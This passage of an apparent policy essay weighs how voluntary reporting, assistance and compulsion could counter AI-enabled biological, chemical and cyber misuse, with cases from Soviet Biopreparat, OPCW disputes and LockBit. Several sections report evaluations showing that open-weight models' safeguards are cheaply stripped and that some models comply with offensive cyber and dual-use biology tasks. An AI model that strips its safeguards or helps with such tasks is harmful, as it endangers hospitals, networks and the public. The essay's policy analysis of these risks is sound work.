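However, openness might have removed one motive for the Soviet programme. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme until he toured their former sites in December 1991. This is one man's account, and his superiors may have known that the Americans had no such programme. But if others believed it too, an exchange of inspections might have weakened the case for the programme inside the Soviet government. Written reports could not have done this, because each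 side expected the other to lie.

The case does not refute the first premise, which concerns non-state actors, because Soviet leaders did not want terrorists to have anthrax. But their programme left thousands of people who knew how to make it, and after 1991 many of them had hardly any income. Russia was now closer to the willing but poor state in the model. Western governments paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, partly through a centre that opened in Moscow in 1994.

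Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists, and reported in 2005 that about a fifth would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Those who had received Western grants were less willing to go. The survey measured only what scientists said they would do, and the grants may have gone to those who were already less likely to leave. Still, it is some evidence that assistance worked in Russia, where it would have been useless or harmful ten years earlier.

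### Britain's accusations against Russia

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the inspectors and penalties that the BWC lacks, but accusations of violating it are just as serious. At the OPCW's annual conference in November 2026, Britain called Russia the gravest threat to the treaty, in a speech published as the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Britain holds Russian operatives responsible for the 2018 Novichok attack, which led to the death of a bystander, Dawn Sturgess. It also accuses Russia over the Novichok poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, and considers it highly likely that Navalny died in 2024 from another poison, epibatidine. Britain also says Russian troops are using toxic chemicals in Ukraine.

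Russia denies responsibility for the poisonings and denies using chemical weapons in Ukraine. It has accused Ukraine of using toxic chemicals itself.

The evidence on Ukraine includes laboratory findings as well as government accusations. OPCW laboratories found CS, a tear gas, in samples from a Ukrainian trench in 2024, although the organisation did not say who had used it. The treaty lets police use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare. Shortly before the 2026 conference, Ukraine published a national investigation that blamed Russian forces. According to Britain, OPCW staff confirmed that the investigation's methods met OPCW standards. That does not mean they endorsed every conclusion, and Britain asked for an independent OPCW investigation as the next step, to identify those responsible.

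Russia has experienced chemists and decades of practice with the treaty's rules, so if the accusations are true, its government is breaking those rules by choice rather than for lack of capacity. Assistance would not change that choice, and reports would not reveal it because Russia would write them itself.

The penalties so far have not changed Russia's behavior. After the 2018 Salisbury attack, more than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats, and several imposed sanctions. In 2023 the OPCW's members declined to re-elect Russia to the Executive Council. Britain says the violations continued. If so, Russia must have expected to gain more from them than it would lose through penalties. Its Security Council veto protects it from the heaviest ones. Similar penalties for breaking an AI body's rules would therefore be unlikely to stop a great power, though they might sway a smaller state with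 less to gain and more to lose.

Syria's record with the OPCW suggests that a change of government can bring cooperation where assistance and penalties have failed. Bashar al-Assad's government never completed its chemical weapons declaration, even after OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. Assad fell in December 2024, and the new authorities began to cooperate. The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 chemical munitions in August 2026. The new authorities needed money and specialists, and could use them quickly because the OPCW already had people who knew the sites and the unanswered questions. Britain has made £7 million available for the Syrians' own destruction work and £3.85 million for the OPCW's missions there.

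## Misuse that a voluntary system does not reach

Even if all its members cooperate, a system built on reports will miss attackers whom no member can detect, and it cannot reach attackers whom a government protects. Suppose the single reporting desk is open and has enough staff, and members answer its calls. Marenia has trained its police and has a working response team. The table shows how that system would handle four kinds of misuse.

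| Case | Who would notice | Whom they could tell | What help could follow | What only compulsion could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and runs it privately | Suppliers, neighbours or the victim, but no developer | Local police and, through the desk, other likely targets | Forensic work, medical help, software fixes | Tests before release; nothing can recall existing copies |
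| A developer finds misuse, has no legal duty to report it and stays silent | The developer's own staff | Nobody, unless an employee speaks up | Help for the developer's government in drafting a reporting law | A duty to report, with penalties |
| A government shelters a criminal hacking group and ignores alerts | The victims | The desk, other targets, countries that host the group's servers | Restoring systems, blocking servers, tracing ransoms | Arrests and sanctions |
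| A country outside the system hosts the laboratory or servers | Foreign suppliers, network companies, victims | The desk, which has no contact in the host country | Border checks and warnings in neighbouring countries | Entry to the site, or a cut in supplies from abroad |

### A private copy of an open-weight model

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, tested several open-weight models and found that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", according to RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026). When someone runs a private copy of a model, the developer also has no records of its use to check.

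Some models refuse so little that an attacker could skip this step. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American testing institute CAISI, covers a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack on a known software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were right. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. These results are compatible with CAISI's, because a request to exploit a flaw need not sound malicious.

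In hacking, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly half a year. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind. Epoch AI, the research group that published Barry's estimate, puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months. These estimates rest on different tests, so they don't show whether the gap in hacking has changed since the summer.

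If open-weight models remain six or seven months behind, then by about April 2027 anyone could download one as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. This is an extrapolation, and AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the largest recent jumps.

Open-weight models can already endanger badly defended networks. In July, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours to break into. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. Nobody was defending the simulated network, but a small hospital's network may also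 be undefended at night. AISI estimates that a long run on such a network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, so cost is not much of an obstacle.

In biology, too, open-weight models answer nearly as well as closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that in August 2025 OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of laboratory know-how. But a group with good answers would still have to obtain materials, make the agent and release it. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, says it is very hard to test how much a model helps with that whole process.

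The reporting desk would hear about this group only if it bought something suspicious, talked to someone or attacked. But reports about closed models could still help, because open-weight models will be able to do roughly the same things some months later. AISI calls this gap "preparation time" for defenders. If a developer told the desk in January that its closed model could break into a common type of hospital software, Marenia would have until about the summer to update that software in its hospitals.

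A government could compel developers to test models before publishing the weights. Once the weights are published, no one can stop them spreading. Few developers test thoroughly. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one met all four of their proposed practices, and most met none. Z.ai showed more restraint in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at exploiting flaws. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

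Testing is useful only if a developer can act on a bad result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear how well tamper-resistant safeguards work against real attackers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, filtering dangerous material out of the training data is currently the safeguard that is hardest to remove later. If neither safeguard made a model safe enough, the developer's remaining choice would be not to publish it. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty that would let a network of national AI institutes pause the development of models the institutes judged too risky.

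A general ban on open weights would have serious drawbacks. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July letter that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Many of these companies have a commercial interest in open models, but Hugging Face did need one to investigate its own break-in. It seems better to restrict only models that fail a test for biological weapons or highly autonomous hacking. This narrower restriction would still require China's agreement and would not affect copies people already have.

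### A developer that stays silent

Suppose a developer notices that a customer in Marenia keeps asking how to grow a dangerous virus. The developer closes the account but tells nobody, because its country has no reporting law. The customer then moves to another model.

Anthropic has found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and CBS News reports that it banned the accounts and reported them. The silent developer could do the same, since it also runs its own model. But the desk cannot tell from outside whether a silent developer has found misuse, so it would not know that it needed to persuade the developer to report.

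The desk could make reporting easier by offering a standard form, confidentiality and one number to call. This would persuade a developer to report if it had held back because it did not know whom to tell, or feared sending a customer's name to the wrong government. Some developers may also miss misuse because they are bad at looking for it. It would help them if American and Chinese experts exchanged methods for testing whether models help with biological or chemical weapons, as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) suggest in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*.

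None of this would persuade a developer that expects to lose customers if it reports. INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* recommends that governments consider mandates where competition prevents companies from adopting good practice voluntarily. American and Chinese organisations endorsed the recommendations. An assistance body could send lawyers to help the developer's government write a reporting law, but only if that government wanted one.

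Other governments can require the developer to report as a condition of selling in their markets. The European Union's AI Act already covers foreign developers that sell there, but its reporting duty begins only once harm has happened, so the EU would have to widen the duty to cover the customer in Marenia. It would also need a way to find out that the developer had failed to report, perhaps through an employee or through police who later seized the customer's laptop. A developer that sells nothing in Europe could ignore the rule.

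Market conditions do even less to prevent misuse of open-weight models. An article in Just Security proposes that the US government and American developers write standards for trustworthy models, covering weaknesses such as hidden backdoors. The US standards agency could issue these standards but not make them binding. If Congress did, American companies would stop using models that failed, but an attacker could still download them.

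### A government that shelters hackers

Suppose a criminal group encrypts the records of Marenia's hospital and demands a ransom. The group's home government gets some benefit from the group's work, or at least isn't harmed by it, and ignores every message sent through the UN directory or by the reporting desk.

Much can still be done without that government's help. The hospital can restore its records from backups, and the desk can warn other hospitals about the method. The group's servers may also be in a more cooperative country. In February 2024, police from ten countries took control of the systems of LockBit, then the most active ransomware group. They shut down 34 servers in Europe, the United States and Australia, and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. But LockBit was back online within days, and the man whom Britain and the United States later named as its leader was in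 Russia, out of their reach.

It never fully recovered, though. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid ransomware groups about $814 million in 2024, 35% less than the year before. Better backups and victims' growing reluctance to pay probably explain part of the fall. The police used warrants to compel, but only against property in their own countries, so they needed one another's help more than power over Russia.

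Only the home government can arrest hackers who stay in their own country. Russia did so once, in January 2022, when its security service detained members of the REvil group at America's request. Cooperation ended a few weeks later, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

Sanctions are the usual substitute. They seldom change the sheltering government's policy, but they make it illegal for people in the sanctioning country to pay the group, which reduces its income. After the US sanctioned it in 2019, the Russian group Evil Corp repeatedly changed its ransomware so that victims would not know whom they were paying. Sanctions can also discourage reports, because a hospital that reports paying a sanctioned group may be admitting an offence. The US Treasury tries to limit this by treating prompt, complete reports to the police as a reason for leniency. Marenia should copy that rule if it ever imposes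 its own sanctions.

### A laboratory or server outside the system

A country may stay outside the system because of poverty, suspicion or a quarrel with its members, without meaning to protect anyone. If an attacker works there, the desk has no contact to call. The desk could still try the World Health Organization or Interpol, to which almost every country belongs. Resolution 1540 also requires the country to outlaw work by non-state actors on biological and chemical weapons, regardless of what else it has joined.

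Servers are easier to act against from abroad than laboratories because they need connections to other countries' networks. In November 2008 two network companies disconnected McColo, a hosting firm in California that many spammers used, after a journalist sent them evidence. Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost overnight but recovered within months. No government ordered the disconnection, and the companies could have done the same to a firm in a country that ignored requests for help, as long as they carried its traffic.

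Nobody can disconnect a laboratory in this way. If the host refuses entry, outsiders can only watch the borders and refuse to supply the laboratory. The Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries, has coordinated controls since 1985 on chemicals, pathogens and equipment that could go into weapons. It now has 43 members, including the European Union. Each member punishes its own exporters if they break the rules, so the controls work without the host's consent, but the host can buy from a country that has no controls. Training customs officers in such countries is therefore one of the more useful things an assistance body can do about a laboratory it cannot visit.

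Export controls suit equipment much better than AI models. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of advanced closed models but exempting published weights, which anyone could already download. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May. Chip controls can slow the training of new models, but an attacker who needs to run an existing one can rent a few chips almost anywhere.

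### Safeguards that work whatever model was used

An attacker who avoids every AI developer may still have to buy DNA, obtain chemicals or find an unpatched flaw. Safeguards at these points work against all four kinds of misuse, and also against people who don't use AI.

DNA suppliers can check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which do both, have long supplied about 80% of the market, but an attacker can order from a supplier outside the consortium. Suppose 45 of 50 suppliers screen perfectly and five do not screen at all. A customer who picks one at random has a 10% chance of finding a supplier that does not screen. If suppliers do not share refusals, the customer can keep trying others, and the chance rises to 28% within three orders and 69% within ten. If the first supplier to refuse an order reports it immediately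 to the police and they act on it, the chance stays at 10%. Sharing refusals could therefore make misuse much harder, even before the last five suppliers are required to screen.

Screening is imperfect. In a test published in 2024, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. AI can make screening harder by redesigning a toxin so that its sequence no longer resembles the one on the list. Microsoft researchers showed this in 2025. They had no authority over the suppliers, but the suppliers voluntarily worked with them to repair the screening software, which then caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

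Assistance can also remove cost as an excuse for not screening, since suppliers can already get good screening software free. But only a law can make a company screen if it attracts customers by asking no questions. The law also has to cover the desktop machines that print DNA in a laboratory, as the INHR/CNAS recommendations propose. A government can achieve part of this by setting conditions on the purchases it funds. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, though President Trump ordered a revision of that policy the following year.

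Chemical ingredients are harder to control because many have ordinary uses. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo bought chemicals for sarin through front companies. In 1993 Australian customs officers caught members of the sect flying in with hydrochloric acid in bottles labelled as hand soap, and a court fined two of them. The sect then tested sarin on sheep at a remote Australian farm, and in 1995 it released the gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. Australia had enforced its law on dangerous air cargo, but nobody connected the seizure with what was happening in Japan. A report to an international desk might have helped if someone there had known what to ask.

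Sellers notice odd purchases before customs officers do. The European Union requires sellers to report suspicious purchases of certain ingredients for explosives within 24 hours, and a government could extend this duty to ingredients for poison gas. International assistance could provide the list of chemicals and the training, but the duty needs a penalty because shops may lose the customers they report.

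Faster software repair needs the least compulsion, since most software makers want their products to be safe, and it has become urgent. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave the model GLM-5.3 some Firefox repairs that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked backwards from them to build attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A software maker can close this patch gap by publishing a repair only when users can install it, although that is awkward for projects that do all their work in public.

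There may be too few people to make the repairs. In late October 2026, researchers disclosed so many critical flaws so quickly that people called the period "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency responders were under strain, and takes the strain as a sign that the system was working. That may be true for large companies. Marenia's hospital must wait for its two technicians, and would benefit more from a third technician than from any law. Legal compulsion is useful against makers that stop supporting devices after selling them, which is why the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require security updates from December 2027.

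Most of these remedies, apart from sanctions and market conditions, require a government to compel only companies on its own territory. An assistance body cannot pass a DNA screening law, but it can help 50 governments write one and train the people who will enforce it. The lack of international enforcement is therefore a smaller handicap than it appears, except where a government does not want the law.

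### The case for detection and resilience

Attackers can stay out of a voluntary reporting system, but most of their victims will be in it. A group that uses a private model in a country that ignores requests for help still has to get past the target's defences. If Marenia's hospital has working backups, the group earns no ransom, whichever country shelters it. Antidotes at the hospital and police who can recognise a poison workshop help regardless of which model was used to plan the attack or whether its developer reported the misuse.

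Punishment also requires identifying the attacker, which investigators often do late or never. Backups and disease surveillance help even when the attacker is unknown. They are also useful against accidents and natural outbreaks, so a government has reason to pay for them even if it doubts that AI-enabled attacks are likely. They require nothing from the states least likely to cooperate. The Singapore Consensus recommends stronger resilience because nobody can rely on prevention alone once a model's weights are public.

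Resilience may even deter some attackers. RAND (2026) published a strategy in August that combines nine safeguards. Some restrict information and materials, while others detect misuse, trace attackers or speed up the response. RAND expects lone individuals to be the easiest to stop by cutting off materials. A well-funded group can get around such barriers, but may give up if an attack looks likely to fail or be traced to it.

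This argument seems right for most cyberattacks and many chemical ones. The harm is usually local, the victims can often recover or get treatment, and defenders learn something from each failure, so a system that stopped 19 attacks in 20 would be a great success.

### When one success is too many

For a contagious pathogen, stopping 19 attacks in 20 may not be enough, because a single success could kill millions. If there were 20 serious attempts over several decades, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64%. Cutting the 5% to 1% would reduce that to 18%. The number of attempts is invented, and there may never be 20, but the comparison shows how much the last few gaps in prevention matter.

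Detection after release is also less useful. Many governments and vaccine makers aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, about a third of the time it took for Covid-19. An outbreak found at 100 cases and doubling every week would grow to more than 1.6 million cases in those 14 weeks. Masks, isolation and closed borders would slow the spread, but a country with few laboratories might not find the outbreak until there were many more than 100 cases.

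A voluntary system leaves every country exposed to these attacks if one DNA supplier does not screen orders, or if one developer publishes a model able to guide a novice through making a pandemic virus. RAND's August report finds that several of the safeguards it describes lose their effect if the United States acts alone. Governments should therefore make a few measures compulsory, starting with DNA screening and tests for biological dangers before a developer publishes a model's weights, and put pressure on countries that refuse to adopt them. It would be reasonable to restrict trade in DNA and laboratory equipment with a country that lets its suppliers sell to anyone.

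A compulsory system would still leave some risk, because inspectors can miss a small laboratory, and a state with its own DNA synthesis machines and scientists needs no outside supplier. RAND warns that some of the safeguards will take years to build, so governments that wait for proof that AI has made such an attack possible may not have them in time.
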